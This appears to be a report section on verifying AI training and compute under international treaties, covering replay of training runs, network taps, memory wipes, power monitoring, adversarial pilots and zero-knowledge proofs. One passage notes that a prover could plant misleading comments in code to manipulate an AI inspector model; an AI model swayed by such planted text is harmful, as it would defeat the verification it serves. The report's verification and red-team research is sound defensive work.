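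The verifier has a similar worry about the traffic leaving the prover's servers. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how well a permitted computation predicts each output. An output with predicted probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits that the prediction does not explain. An exact replay would leave no unexplained bits, but if the replay gives every token a probability of 98%, each token carries about 0.03 of them, and a million tokens could hide about 3.6 kilobytes of data.

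### Deciding what the program does

Even if the facility is perfectly secure and a program replays correctly, someone has to decide whether the treaty allows that program. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* treats replay and this judgement as separate stages and leaves both to other work.

The decision is simple if the treaty has a list of approved programs and models, because the replay room can check hashes against it. It is much harder for new code. Rice's theorem implies that no method can tell, for every program, whether its code will behave in a certain way. A treaty can avoid this problem by restricting how developers write their code, or by rejecting any program that the reviewers can't classify.

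Cankaya suggests using AI models as inspectors inside the room. One prototype reads private files and can answer only "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error", so each answer reveals at most two bits. But a prover could write comments in its code to mislead the AI inspector, and Cankaya lists resistance to such attacks as an open problem.

Human reviewers might judge unusual code better, but they would also learn how it works. Frontier developers change their training code often, and each change could contain a method worth stealing. Limits on data leaving the room do little to stop a reviewer from remembering a good idea. A prover will therefore want a check that works without anyone on the verifier's side reading its code.

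### Limiting each unit of work

Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, propose such a check for data centres that are only supposed to run finished models. They call a workload compartmentalized if it divides into small, separate units. Each unit $i$ turns an input $x_i$ into an output $y_i$ and stays within three limits:

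$$|x_i| \le X, \qquad |y_i| \le Y, \qquad \text{compute}_i \le C$$

Here $|x_i|$ and $|y_i|$ are the sizes of the input and output. The weights don't count as input, because the prover commits to them in advance and they stay fixed.

Ordinary inference fits this pattern, since an answer depends on the fixed model and a fairly short prompt. At 4 bytes per token, a million-token prompt takes 4 megabytes. A training step also needs the result of all previous steps. For a trillion-weight model, that result is a training state of about 14 terabytes, 3.5 million times the size of the prompt. The prover could avoid loading this state by starting each unit from the original model and repeating all the training so far, but the unit would then exceed the limit on compute.

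The verifier can check these limits without knowing what the program does, so the replay can run on the prover's own machine. The verifier has to confirm how large the inputs and outputs were, that the machine had no other data, and how much computing it could have done in the time the replay took. Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre could not pass their checks while doing a frontier training run, even with training algorithms designed to pass them.

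The limits may not stop smaller kinds of training. The fine-tuning checkpoints that Xia and colleagues saved for a 7-billion-weight model took up about 61 megabytes. A 4-megabyte input limit would block them, but they would get through if a treaty allowed users to submit a gigabyte of video. A prover might then fine-tune a model by passing a small set of added weights from one unit to the next. The limits would also allow a prover to generate text for another model to learn from, because that is ordinary inference.

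Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* builds on the same idea without using replay. It divides the data centre into small groups of chips and limits each group's outside traffic to what inference needs. At 10 megabytes per second, for example, a group could send 2.5 million tokens every second, but one full 8-bit update to a trillion weights would take 28 hours. A router also assigns requests to the groups at random, which makes it harder to give each group a fixed part in a hidden training run. This design needs no replay room, but it gives the verifier no evidence that the outputs came from the declared model.

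Compartmentalization helps a treaty that bans large training runs in certain data centres. It is meant to exclude all such runs, so it can't distinguish permitted ones from forbidden ones. States that want to continue training under agreed rules would still need either zero-knowledge proofs of the properties they care about or someone to examine the code and data.

### Accounting for the chips

Replay can only check declared work, so all of these facilities depend on chip accounting, both inside declared data centres and in the search for hidden ones. A prover will cheat wherever it is least likely to be caught, so if replay exposes 99% of false declarations but inspectors find only 10% of hidden data centres, the prover will build a hidden one.

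To find hidden chips, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking randomly sampled chips from the factory until their owners destroy them. Inspectors would check where each sampled chip is and who owns it. A register of chips would make this easier. Small purchases could be exempt, but inspectors would then have to watch for buyers who assemble a large cluster from many small orders.

Inside declared data centres, replay can help account for electricity use. Suppose the chips used 100 megawatt-hours, and the declared work could have taken anywhere from 80 to 100, depending on the data. Hidden work might then have used up to 20. If a replay shows that the declared work takes 97 to 99, at most 3 megawatt-hours remain unexplained.

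*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that this method would leave some uncertainty. The replay room has different cooling from the data centre, and perhaps different chips, so the same work uses a slightly different amount of energy. The meter also can't measure how efficiently the hidden work ran. A prover could choose a number format and data that need little energy per operation, and so fit more computing into the unexplained 3 megawatt-hours than the verifier expects.

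## Pilot exercises and adversarial tests

Nobody has yet tested training replay between two parties that distrust each other. Two companies are building pilots for related kinds of verification, and researchers have measured how well a few components work in isolation, mostly on a single machine.

### Pilots under construction

Amodo is building its recomputation system in Sheffield on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Network taps will record the traffic, and the replay will check tokens with DiFR. Tom Milton, who runs the company, calls the system an "inference verification pilot" in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026). Amodo says verification could one day support claims that training used agreed code and data, but this pilot will not test such claims. No results from the complete system are known.

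Some of the hardware such pilots need is also at an early stage. The tap in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* was still a design in April 2026, when its developers expected a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Milton estimates that only about 15 engineers in the world work full time on AI verification, and that technical research for international agreements receives less than £15 million in total. Milton has an interest in seeing that funding rise, but a field this small could hardly have tested much yet.

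Lucid Computing is working with a government-funded European research institute that runs its own clusters. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project that starts with two servers, each with eight H100 chips. The first version of the testbed is meant to check where the chips are, whether their activity matches the declared jobs, and which model they have loaded.

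The institute's red team writes the test plan without showing it to Lucid, and the two sides agree on publication rules before testing starts, so Lucid can't suppress a bad result. The team will try to replace firmware, forge the chips' certificates, falsify power readings, hide messages in network traffic and tamper with the equipment. Lucid has described the overall plan and its targets, but no findings are known yet.

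Lucid aims to use power consumption to estimate how much computing is done, with an error of at most 10%. That would be useful on 16 chips, but on a cluster of 100,000 chips, 10,000 could do undeclared work within that error. Lucid also aims to detect any GPU moved without permission and any traffic above an agreed limit, and to fix every serious vulnerability that the red team finds.

The first version could not support replay because it commits to measurements of the network traffic, not its contents, so a verifier would have nothing to compare a recomputed result with. Lucid plans to develop recomputation prototypes that red teams can attack in its partners' clusters. It reports, citing Amodo's review of the field, that red-teaming of recomputation has not started and that work on securing the replay servers is not on track. Lucid also has a separate one-cabinet site for testing power,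 network and physical monitoring, but the site has no fast network for training.

Both companies' plans are in line with the general view at a May 2026 workshop of more than 100 researchers and engineers. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods and is commercially useful, while assurance of training was a direction for future research. The organisers' list of topics, in *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), includes the question of how partial re-execution could give strong guarantees despite nondeterminism and adversarial manipulation, which the workshop did not settle.

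### Proving that a machine's memory is empty

A verifier may want proof that a machine has erased everything it held. Such proof would stop an undeclared job in a data centre from keeping its results after the wipe, and would confirm that a machine in a replay room had no claimed results left to copy.

The verifier can't simply tell the machine to delete its files, because the machine might not obey. In Amodo's *Memory Wipes*, the verifier instead makes the machine fill its memory with data that leave no room for anything else:

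1. The verifier sends a short random seed.
2. The machine uses the seed to calculate a value, called a label, for every location in its memory.
3. The verifier asks for the labels at random locations and allows very little time for each answer.

A machine that had secretly kept a file would be missing some labels and would have to recalculate them when asked. The method makes this slow by calculating each label from earlier ones:

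$$L(n) = H(n \,\|\, L(p_1) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, L(p_k))$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, and $p_1$ to $p_k$ are the labels that label $n$ depends on. Recalculating one missing label means recalculating many of those before it. The wipe is secure if this takes at least $\gamma$ hashes and the machine can compute only $q < \gamma$ before the deadline. Amodo's processor computed 40.9 million hashes per second, or 40,900 within a one-millisecond deadline. The method requires $\gamma$ to be a power of two, so Amodo chose 65,536.

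Some labels are too easy to recalculate, so the machine has to discard them. Filling 130 gibibytes as a single block would take 61 hours, because the machine would compute about 2,000 labels for each one it kept. Splitting the memory into small blocks makes this much faster. Amodo estimates from tests on an H200 server that wiping the chip memory and RAM of one tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes.

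Disks take far longer to wipe. Amodo filled a one-terabyte drive in about 95 minutes, at an average of about 160 megabytes per second, although the drive's advertised speed was 4,000. At that rate, wiping a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage would take about 24 hours. This estimate is extrapolated from one drive, and writing to several drives at once might reduce the time.

Amodo expects the part of a rack that can't be wiped to be under one gibibyte. Some readers concluded that the method would leave more than 100 terabytes unwiped, but that figure may refer to a wipe that skips the drives. The test closest to a complete wipe used a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, and wiped its drive and more than 1,900 megabytes of its 2 gigabytes of RAM.

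A larger system is harder to wipe because the memory in every part has to be full at the same time. Otherwise the prover could move hidden data from one tray to another ahead of the verifier. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

How fast a wipe must be depends on its purpose. To prevent hidden training in a data centre that is only supposed to run models, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping memory every few minutes, before the prover can finish sending out a new checkpoint. Even a 43-minute wipe is too slow for that. Training replay can tolerate slower wipes. If a rack needs 12.5 days to replay one segment of a large run, a 24-hour wipe after each segment adds only about 8% to the total time.

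### Listening to the power supply

An electrical sensor could check a prover's declaration without relying on the prover's logs or the chip's own reports. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) put a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in current, around a GPU's power cables and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training.

Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to the permitted work only, in this test idling and inference. The monitor flags any current that looks different, so it needs no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways. In one set of tests, the GPU alternated between declared inference and hidden training. The monitor detected all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

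It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and the rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every hour and a half to one every two weeks. At one per 8.8 hours, 10,000 GPUs with separate monitors would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could act on fewer of these by responding only when many chips raise an alarm together, since a large training run uses many chips at once.

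The monitor depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle, which made the omission obvious. Secret training by the operator during the recording was harder to notice, because the monitor could learn to accept training and then miss it later without any unusual alarms.

Under an agreement that permits some training, the reference recording would have to include training, and the monitor would need to distinguish the declared run from a different one. Kimpson's test did not attempt that. It also used one GPU, and the operator did not adapt to the monitor.

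The data for a harder test may already exist. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes 930 recordings from an H200 at Amodo. They cover 17 models, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Researchers could use such recordings to test whether one kind of training looks different from another. But a single GPU never has to wait for thousands of others, so its current may look quite different from that of a chip in a large cluster.

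### How much of this tests training replay

The work by Amodo, Lucid and Kimpson has not included replaying a segment of a training run. The direct evidence about replay comes from research projects, mainly Gensyn's Open-1B and ReplayAudit.

| Project | Scale | State of the work | Replays training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo's recomputation pilot | A rack of H200s | Under construction | No, inference only |
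| Lucid's testbed | 16 H100s | Project under way, no known findings | Not in the first version |
| Amodo's memory wipe | One server, one drive and a Raspberry Pi | Measured, with estimates for larger systems | No |
| Kimpson's current monitor | One GPU for 23.4 hours | Measured | No |
| Open-1B | 48 H100s for 29.5 days | Complete | Yes, with public data and checkpoints |
| ReplayAudit | Fine-tuning of models with up to 14 billion weights | Working prototype | Yes, with access to the prover's data |

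Neither of the two replay projects had to keep the prover's secrets from the verifier, and neither faced an independent team of attackers. Amodo's and Lucid's projects take secrecy more seriously, and Lucid's has independent attackers, but neither replays training. The hardest combination, a replay that catches a determined cheat without revealing the training method, remains untested at any scale.

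The gap in scale is also large. If a prover split a 90-day run on 100,000 chips into 1,000 equal segments, each segment would take 9,000 chip-days, while the whole of Open-1B took about 1,400. Lucid calls scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips an unsolved problem, and expects the hardest parts to be the number of monitoring devices and making sure that workers have installed them correctly.

### What a convincing training pilot would include

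A pilot can be smaller than a frontier run, but it should be large enough to have some of the same problems. Suppose two parties agree to train a mixture-of-experts model with about 10 billion weights on 1,000 chips for two weeks, finishing with some reinforcement learning. The run would take 14,000 chip-days, ten times as many as Open-1B. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, it would cost about $1 million.

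At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, such a run would crash about seven times, so the logs would have to account for real restarts. It would have only about a 10% chance of a silent chip error, so the organisers should introduce some errors deliberately. This would test whether the parties can tell a faulty chip from fraud, which matters more for a treaty than whether the replay detects that something is wrong.

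Both sides should settle the log format before training begins. The replay team would then try to restart the run using only the log. Each question it had to ask the people who trained the model would reveal a missing field or an unclear definition. This is a demanding test because engineers who work together can fill gaps in a record without noticing.

The replay team should come from a different organisation and install its own software. It should replay some segments on the prover's type of chip and others on a different type. If the first group matched exactly and the second did not, that would show that the record was sound and that hardware differences caused the mismatch. If neither group matched, the organisers would check the logs and the software first.

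A third team would decide where to cheat. It could add forbidden documents to every segment, alter a single segment, tamper with the optimizer's averages, or keep only the reinforcement-learning answers that show a hidden behaviour. It could also submit training code that copies in finished weights, to test whether anyone examines the code. Some runs should contain no cheating, so the replay team can't assume there is something to find. The third team would give a referee a hash of its plan at the start, so nobody could change the plan to suit the results.

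The organisers should score two kinds of miss separately. A verifier may never sample a false segment, and the sampling formula gives the odds of that. It may also replay a false segment and accept it, and only an experiment can show how often that happens. The referee could measure the second kind by giving the replay team a mix of honest segments and known false ones. If the team rejected all 30 of 30 false segments, the organisers could be 95% confident that it would accept fewer than one in ten false segments of the same kind.

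A single round of adversarial testing would not be enough, because a real prover would study the test and adapt. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports five rounds of evasion and detection, with 20 families of evasion strategy on nine types of GPU, and an accuracy of 98.2% in distinguishing training from other work. A replay pilot could follow the same pattern, letting the attackers see the results of each round before they plan the next.

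The false-alarm rate takes more work to measure than the rate of missed cheating. Confirming that it is at most one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 replays of honest training with no false alarms. If the two-week run had 1,000 segments, replaying each one three times would take three times the run's computation, and the repeats would not be independent tests. If it had 10,000 shorter segments, replaying 3,000 of them once would take about 30% of the run's computation. The 10,000 checkpoints would fill about 1.4 petabytes, or roughly $63,000 of drives at the price Baker and colleagues used.

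Pilots should publish separate figures for the slowdown from deterministic software, the storage, the replay computation and the staff hours spent on disputes. A single total would hide which of these grow with the size of the run.

A separate group of attackers should test for leakage by playing a dishonest verifier. The prover could hide a random 256-bit key and a short description of an invented training method among its files. The attackers would supply the verifier's equipment, choose the segments to replay and try to get either secret out of the room through radio signals, deliberate faults or the official answers. The result would be the number of bits they recovered.

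According to Milton, Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites around 1988 to 1990 to learn whether it could prove compliance without exposing confidential information. Milton suggests similar experiments in the data centres of Britain's AI Growth Zones, areas where the government is encouraging AI infrastructure, with national security experts acting as the attackers. A developer could also start with a mock inspection of itself, which would not expose its secrets to a rival.

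### Joint exercises between states

Supporters of joint trials often cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. In the closest equivalent for training replay, two states would each train a model without valuable secrets and let the other replay parts of the run. Milton wants Britain's AI Security Institute to host joint experiments with companies and other governments, and proposes international experiments for 2027.

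*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) proposes an exchange between verification experts and recommends doing the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely. Panda and McKeon draw on experience in nuclear policy, where they think politics has hindered verification more than technology has. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, 2026) discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods through research that both trust. It considers methods based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Shih, Song and colleagues expect that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further testing with public authorities and industry.

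## Which problems to solve first if a treaty comes soon

Joint tests can take years, and governments may want an agreement before the tests are done. Researchers disagree about which verification tools to build first. The best order depends on how long each tool takes to build and how soon an agreement might come.

### How much time there may be

Astral Codex Ten gives the shortest published estimate, one to two years for Plan A's monitoring technology, which would show the United States and China what is happening inside each other's licensed data centres. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimated in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that cryptographic proofs of training could reach a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months. They expect chips built specially for verification to take six to ten years, from specification to deployment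 across clusters. Ansari estimates that security features in chips would take five and a half to eight years, including the time for them to become widespread.

None of these figures covers a complete system for training replay, and the shorter ones may be optimistic. Amodo dates the start of the verification field to just before the release of GPT-3 in 2020, and more than six years later the first recomputation pilots are still being built. But the field has had very few engineers, so its past speed is weak evidence of how fast a well-funded effort could move.

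Forecasts of AI progress give no clear deadline. In *AI 2040*, the full text of Plan A, the AI Futures Project expects companies to build AI that is smarter than humans within one to ten years. In its scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. Almost none of the tools would be ready if such AI arrived in one year, but all of them might be if it took ten. There are signs that progress is speeding up. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, published in December 2026, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say that a graph of pretraining results by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shows "remarkable acceleration" over the previous year or so.

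Diplomacy is at an earlier stage than the technology. The US and China have a dialogue on AI, and IFP, an American think tank, recommends using it to prepare verification measures. IFP also reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The poll shows public support for a slowdown in the US, but not that either government is ready to let the other inspect its data centres.

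### Inference first or training first

Plan A starts with inference-only verification and adds verified training later. Inference is easier to check because the weights stay fixed, each request is independent of the others, and ordinary software already gives repeatable results if the prover records a few settings. Until training checks are ready, inspectors could test finished models instead of checking how developers trained them.

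Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against committing all or most technical and political effort to inference-only verification. Lui still sees some use for inference-only checks, which could support a coordinated pause in training. Training verification is arguably harder, and Lui doesn't argue for rushing into it, but it would allow some training to continue, for example below an agreed amount of computation.

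The choice of tools therefore affects which treaties are possible. If only inference checks are ready, governments must either stop all training at monitored sites or leave some training unchecked. A complete stop would rule out fine-tuning that makes a model safer or updates its knowledge. Developers would ask for exemptions, and inspectors would need another way to check the exempt clusters.

Inference-only checks could not enforce Pachocki's own proposal, for example. Developers would keep training but commit not to cross common limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone. One measure for the limits would be perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Replay could confirm that a declared run produced the model that inspectors measured, but it would not stop developers from gaming the measure, which Larsen and colleagues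 say is possible. They point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it is.

The timetable in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, leaves little room for a long delay in starting work on training checks. Developers in the scenario resume scaling up their models in January 2030, about three years from now. If researchers spent one to two years on inference checks before starting on training checks, the harder problem, they would have one to two years left.

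Network taps, hashing, isolated replay rooms and models of chip arithmetic are useful for verifying both inference and training, so it makes sense to build and test them on inference. At the same time, developers could start running deterministic training software and keeping replayable logs. That work should not wait, because a treaty signed in 2029 might cover models whose training began in 2028.

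### Existing data centres or new chips

Chips built for verification could record things that equipment outside the servers cannot. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that their network taps would miss traffic between chips in the same server. Developers often split each layer of a model across those chips, so the taps would leave much of the computation unrecorded. A chip that hashed its own traffic would provide the missing record.

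This would take six to ten years, and until then states would need some way to monitor the millions of chips already in use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also point out that only a handful of companies make such hardware, which is a weakness because the treaty's parties can't rely on any single firm's supply chain.

Two kinds of witness have been proposed for existing clusters. One is a smart network card, which uses its own processor and signed software to hash the traffic passing through it. Operators could install these cards relatively soon, but the manufacturer or someone who altered the software could falsify the hashes. The other is a physical tap that the auditor owns. Smart cards might be good enough for a domestic regulator or an early pilot, but rival states would need the taps.

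Taps also have an unsolved problem. A hash of the traffic is useful only if the prover can later show which part of the computation produced that traffic. NVIDIA's communication library splits gradients and other data into messages in a way that depends on the software and the cluster. With every setting fixed, a replay should produce the same messages, but nobody has yet defined a standard mapping between the numbers in the computation and the messages on the wire. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the central open engineering problem for their network evidence. Defining the mapping would also help a verifier link replayed segments to real traffic, so it is a better use of the next few years than waiting for new chips.

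Chip makers could still start on the new designs in parallel. If states will want verification chips in the mid-2030s, someone has to specify them in the next year or two. Chip design needs different engineers from those who write kernels and build taps, so the two projects compete more for money than for people.

### Audited reports of computer use

A simpler proposal is for companies to report what they use their chips for. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, recommends this as the first step towards slowing AI development. Lifland argues that almost any restriction short of switching off the chips needs these reports, because a company could otherwise break the rule on chips that nobody is watching. Even a rule about safeguards is hard to enforce if the company can turn them off on hidden machines.

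Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how the reports would work:

1. The company logs every job, with its owner, chip type and running time. For research jobs, it also records the code and datasets.
2. AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group. Projects that used more computing are more likely to be chosen.
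4. An outside auditor checks the report.

In their example, research on capabilities takes up 66% of a company's computing without any restriction and 20% with one, while serving customers takes up 51%. The random descriptions would be a fairly good check on large-scale mislabelling. If a tenth of the computing in the second group really went to capabilities research, the chance that at least one of 30 descriptions came from a mislabelled project would be

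$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%$$

The auditor would still have to recognise it from the description.

Dean and Larsen concede that this basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think additional measures could keep the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure. Whether that is good enough depends on the rule. Suppose a company has a million H100 chips and 6% of its computing escapes the audit. At 40% of their peak speed, those 60,000 chips could complete a run of $10^{25}$ operations in about five days, but a run of $10^{27}$ would take about 16 months. The audit could therefore help enforce a limit on a company's total research, but it would be nearly useless against a single small forbidden run.

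A cheating state is also harder to audit than a cheating company. Dean and Larsen want the reports to go through channels where lying carries legal penalties, such as financial disclosures. That should make executives careful, but it won't help if the government enforcing the law has told the company to lie.

The reports are still worth starting early, because they would produce the log of jobs that later checks need. A verifier could pick a training job from the log, replay part of it and compare the result with the entry. This would make the log much harder to falsify, although it would not reveal chips missing from it. Governments could require the reports at home without waiting for a treaty, and companies would gain experience with the record-keeping before a rival state asked to see their records.

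Lifland gives another reason to monitor all research, not just training runs. If a treaty only delays large runs, researchers can keep improving their methods, and a burst of progress may follow when training resumes. Replay doesn't prevent this, because a run can match its declaration exactly and still benefit from years of accumulated improvements.

### Replay or zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptographic proofs might one day make the replay room unnecessary. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve, a system that proves which AI model produced an answer. The provider commits to a model, then produces a zkSNARK, a short proof that a computation was correct. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the computation. Anthropic says one possible use is checking compliance with limits on AI development.

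FlashProve is a prototype, described in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) as "intermediate progress". *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times the computing needed to run the model. A provider that proved one answer in a thousand would need about 7–10% more computing, whereas replaying one in a thousand would add about 0.1%. Some governments might accept the higher figure to avoid building a replay room. But the proof shows only that the declared model gave the answer, not what the provider's other chips were doing, so an inference-only treaty would still need network taps and an inventory of chips.

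Training would take far more compute to prove at that rate. If a 90-day run on 100,000 chips has 1,000 segments, proving one segment with 70 to 95 times the compute originally used would occupy the whole cluster for six to nine days. Proving 20 segments would take four to six months, longer than the run itself.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid most of this overhead by proving only small samples of the arithmetic. The prover first commits to its data, initial weights and a private description of one training step. During the run, its chips hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step. The verifier later names a step and picks random entries from one of these sets. The prover reruns the work on its own GPUs, and a public program checks the selected entries and produces a proof. The verifier sees neither the weights nor the training method.

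With 4,605 random entries, the verifier will almost certainly catch an error that affects at least 1% of them:

$$1 - 0.99^{4605} \approx 1 - 10^{-20}$$

If only one entry in a million is wrong, the chance of detecting it falls to about 0.5%. Like sampling segments, the method can therefore miss a small, well-placed change.

The proofs could also enforce a cap on computation as the run proceeds. Each one would carry a running total $F_t$ and show that

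$$F_t = F_{t-1} + f_t \le F_{\max}$$

where $f_t$ is the computation in step $t$ and $F_{\max}$ is the cap. A prover could not continue past the cap and still produce a valid proof. That would be an advantage over replay, which checks the declaration after the fact.

Much of the groundwork is the same as for replay. The prover still needs deterministic software, which slowed training by 1.6–8.2% in tests on eight H100s. Developers who split layers across chips would need new software, because the available deterministic settings cut communication bandwidth by 64–89%. The prover must also be able to recover the weights at any step the verifier names. For a model with 405 billion weights, saving them for 100 steps takes 81 terabytes. Saving them for every step of a long run would be impractical, so the prover would have to answer questions about old steps by replaying training from an earlier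 checkpoint.

Proof researchers may also need the same detailed models of each chip that emulators use. The proof system described in the paper adds one product at a time and rounds to the nearest value, unlike an H100's tensor cores. Honest training on an H100 would therefore fail the check unless the proof reproduced the chip's own arithmetic.

The riskiest step is a proof of backpropagation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that nobody has demonstrated one for a model with a million weights or more. Earlier work proved single steps of LoRA fine-tuning on models with up to 13 billion weights, but used simplified arithmetic that differs from what GPUs use. The 36-month estimate also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and runs spread over several data centres, which together make up much of frontier training.

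Cankaya proposes starting with recomputation and switching to zero-knowledge proofs if they become viable. That looks right, given how much the two approaches share. An early attempt at the backpropagation proof would also be worth funding. The result would show whether states will need the replay room temporarily or for decades, which affects how much they should spend on it.

### A halt that needs no replay at first

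Some proposals would stop AI development before any of these tools exist. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and checking compliance with inspectors and satellites. A shutdown is easy to verify because the building draws almost no power. The AI Futures Project lists an indefinite halt, lasting at least a few years, among the serious alternatives to its own plan. Proposed conditions for resuming include progress on alignment and reliable lie detectors.

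Replay would have no role on the first day of such a treaty, but it would matter more as states tried to reopen data centres. The pressure to reopen them would begin at once, because closed data centres can't serve customers. If inference checks were ready, states could reopen data centres to run existing models. With replay or something equivalent, they could also permit some training. David argues that having these tools closer to ready would make a treaty less costly and therefore more likely.

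AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that a slowdown need not wait for new technology. It proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading companies, with physical access and permission to read messages, work logs, code and data on computer use. These inspectors could find things that replay would miss, such as a team working on an undeclared project.

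They would also learn nearly everything a rival wants to know. That is a serious drawback under most treaties, but how serious depends on what the treaty keeps secret. The AI Futures Project recommends making all AI research public. If states agreed to that, the training method would no longer need protection, and a replay facility could concentrate on guarding the weights and users' data. A verifier could read the training code openly, which would remove one of the hardest problems in designing the replay room. States that want to keep their methods private should therefore spend more on replay and proofs than states willing to publish their methods.

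A halt could also make replay harder to finish developing. Engineers need working clusters to test taps, logs and deterministic training. A treaty that closed large data centres would have to exempt some for these tests, with inspectors present and limits on what engineers could train there. Testing before the halt would be easier.

### What money can speed up

Adding engineers can speed up some of the work, such as writing deterministic kernels. An automatic test can check whether each kernel gives the same bits every time, so programmers can write many at once and discard those that fail. A similar test compares an emulator's output with the real chip's. These clear tests also make the work well suited to coding agents, which took over quickly in early 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten.

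A state may not trust verification software written by a rival's AI model. Both sides could have their own models examine the code, or each could write its own version and compare results. Comparing results is easy for a kernel that must produce exact bits, but much harder for a program that judges whether someone else's code is permitted.

Other tasks depend on agreements between people, and extra money helps them less:

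| Task | What sets the pace | Would more engineers or AI help? |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic kernels | Programming and testing | A lot |
| Chip emulators | Testing chips, plus missing documentation | A lot, if the chips are available |
| Software for logs | Programming | A lot |
| Cryptographic proofs of training | Unsolved research problems | Somewhat |
| A common log format | Agreement among developers and states | A little |
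| Disclosure of chip arithmetic | Chip makers' consent and legal review | A little |
| Joint pilots | Permission, site access and repeated rounds of attack | A little |
| Rules for unexplained mismatches | Negotiation, using results from pilots | A little |

Pilots are slow partly because each one should build on the last. Lucid Computing's testbed project will take 18 months with only two servers. If researchers need another project of that length to fix the problems the first one reveals, the two will take three years, however many people work on them. Good rules for mismatches depend on the pilots' results, because negotiators need to know how often honest runs fail.

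Work that is slow for these reasons should usually start before software work that engineers can speed up later, unless a pilot can't begin without the software. Enough replay software already exists to start a pilot. Gensyn and ReplayAudit have replayed real training steps, and two states could try replay on a small public model, using identical chips, without waiting for an emulator or a frontier-scale system.

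### A treaty in one, three or eight years

If a tool has a lead time of $L$ years and the treaty starts in $T$ years, the slack is

$$S = T - L$$

A negative number means that the tool would arrive that many years after the treaty begins. The table applies this to the estimates above, assuming that all the work starts now.

| Tool | Lead time | Treaty in 1 year | Treaty in 3 years | Treaty in 8 years |
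|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A's monitoring | 1–2 | −1 to 0 | 1 to 2 | 6 to 7 |
| Two successive 18-month pilots | 3 | −2 | 0 | 5 |
| Proof of concept for training proofs | About 3 | −2 | 0 | 5 |
| Security features in chips | 5.5–8 | −7 to −4.5 | −5 to −2.5 | 0 to 2.5 |
| Purpose-built verification chips | 6–10 | −9 to −5 | −7 to −3 | −2 to 2 |

No research programme has published a ranking of these problems by treaty date. The ranking below is this report's own judgement, based on these estimated lead times, and would change if the estimates changed.

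| Priority | Treaty in 1 year | Treaty in 3 years | Treaty in 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chip inventory, inspections and shutdown procedures | Log format and a joint replay pilot | Proofs of training, starting with backpropagation |
| 2 | Logs of computer use, with training records kept and hashed | Network taps and inference checks | Chip designs and disclosure terms acceptable to both sides |
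| 3 | Network taps and inference checks at a few sites | Deterministic software for expert models and reinforcement learning | Log format and repeated joint pilots |
| 4 | A small replay trial on identical chips | A replay room with the prover's type of chip | Replay as a fallback |

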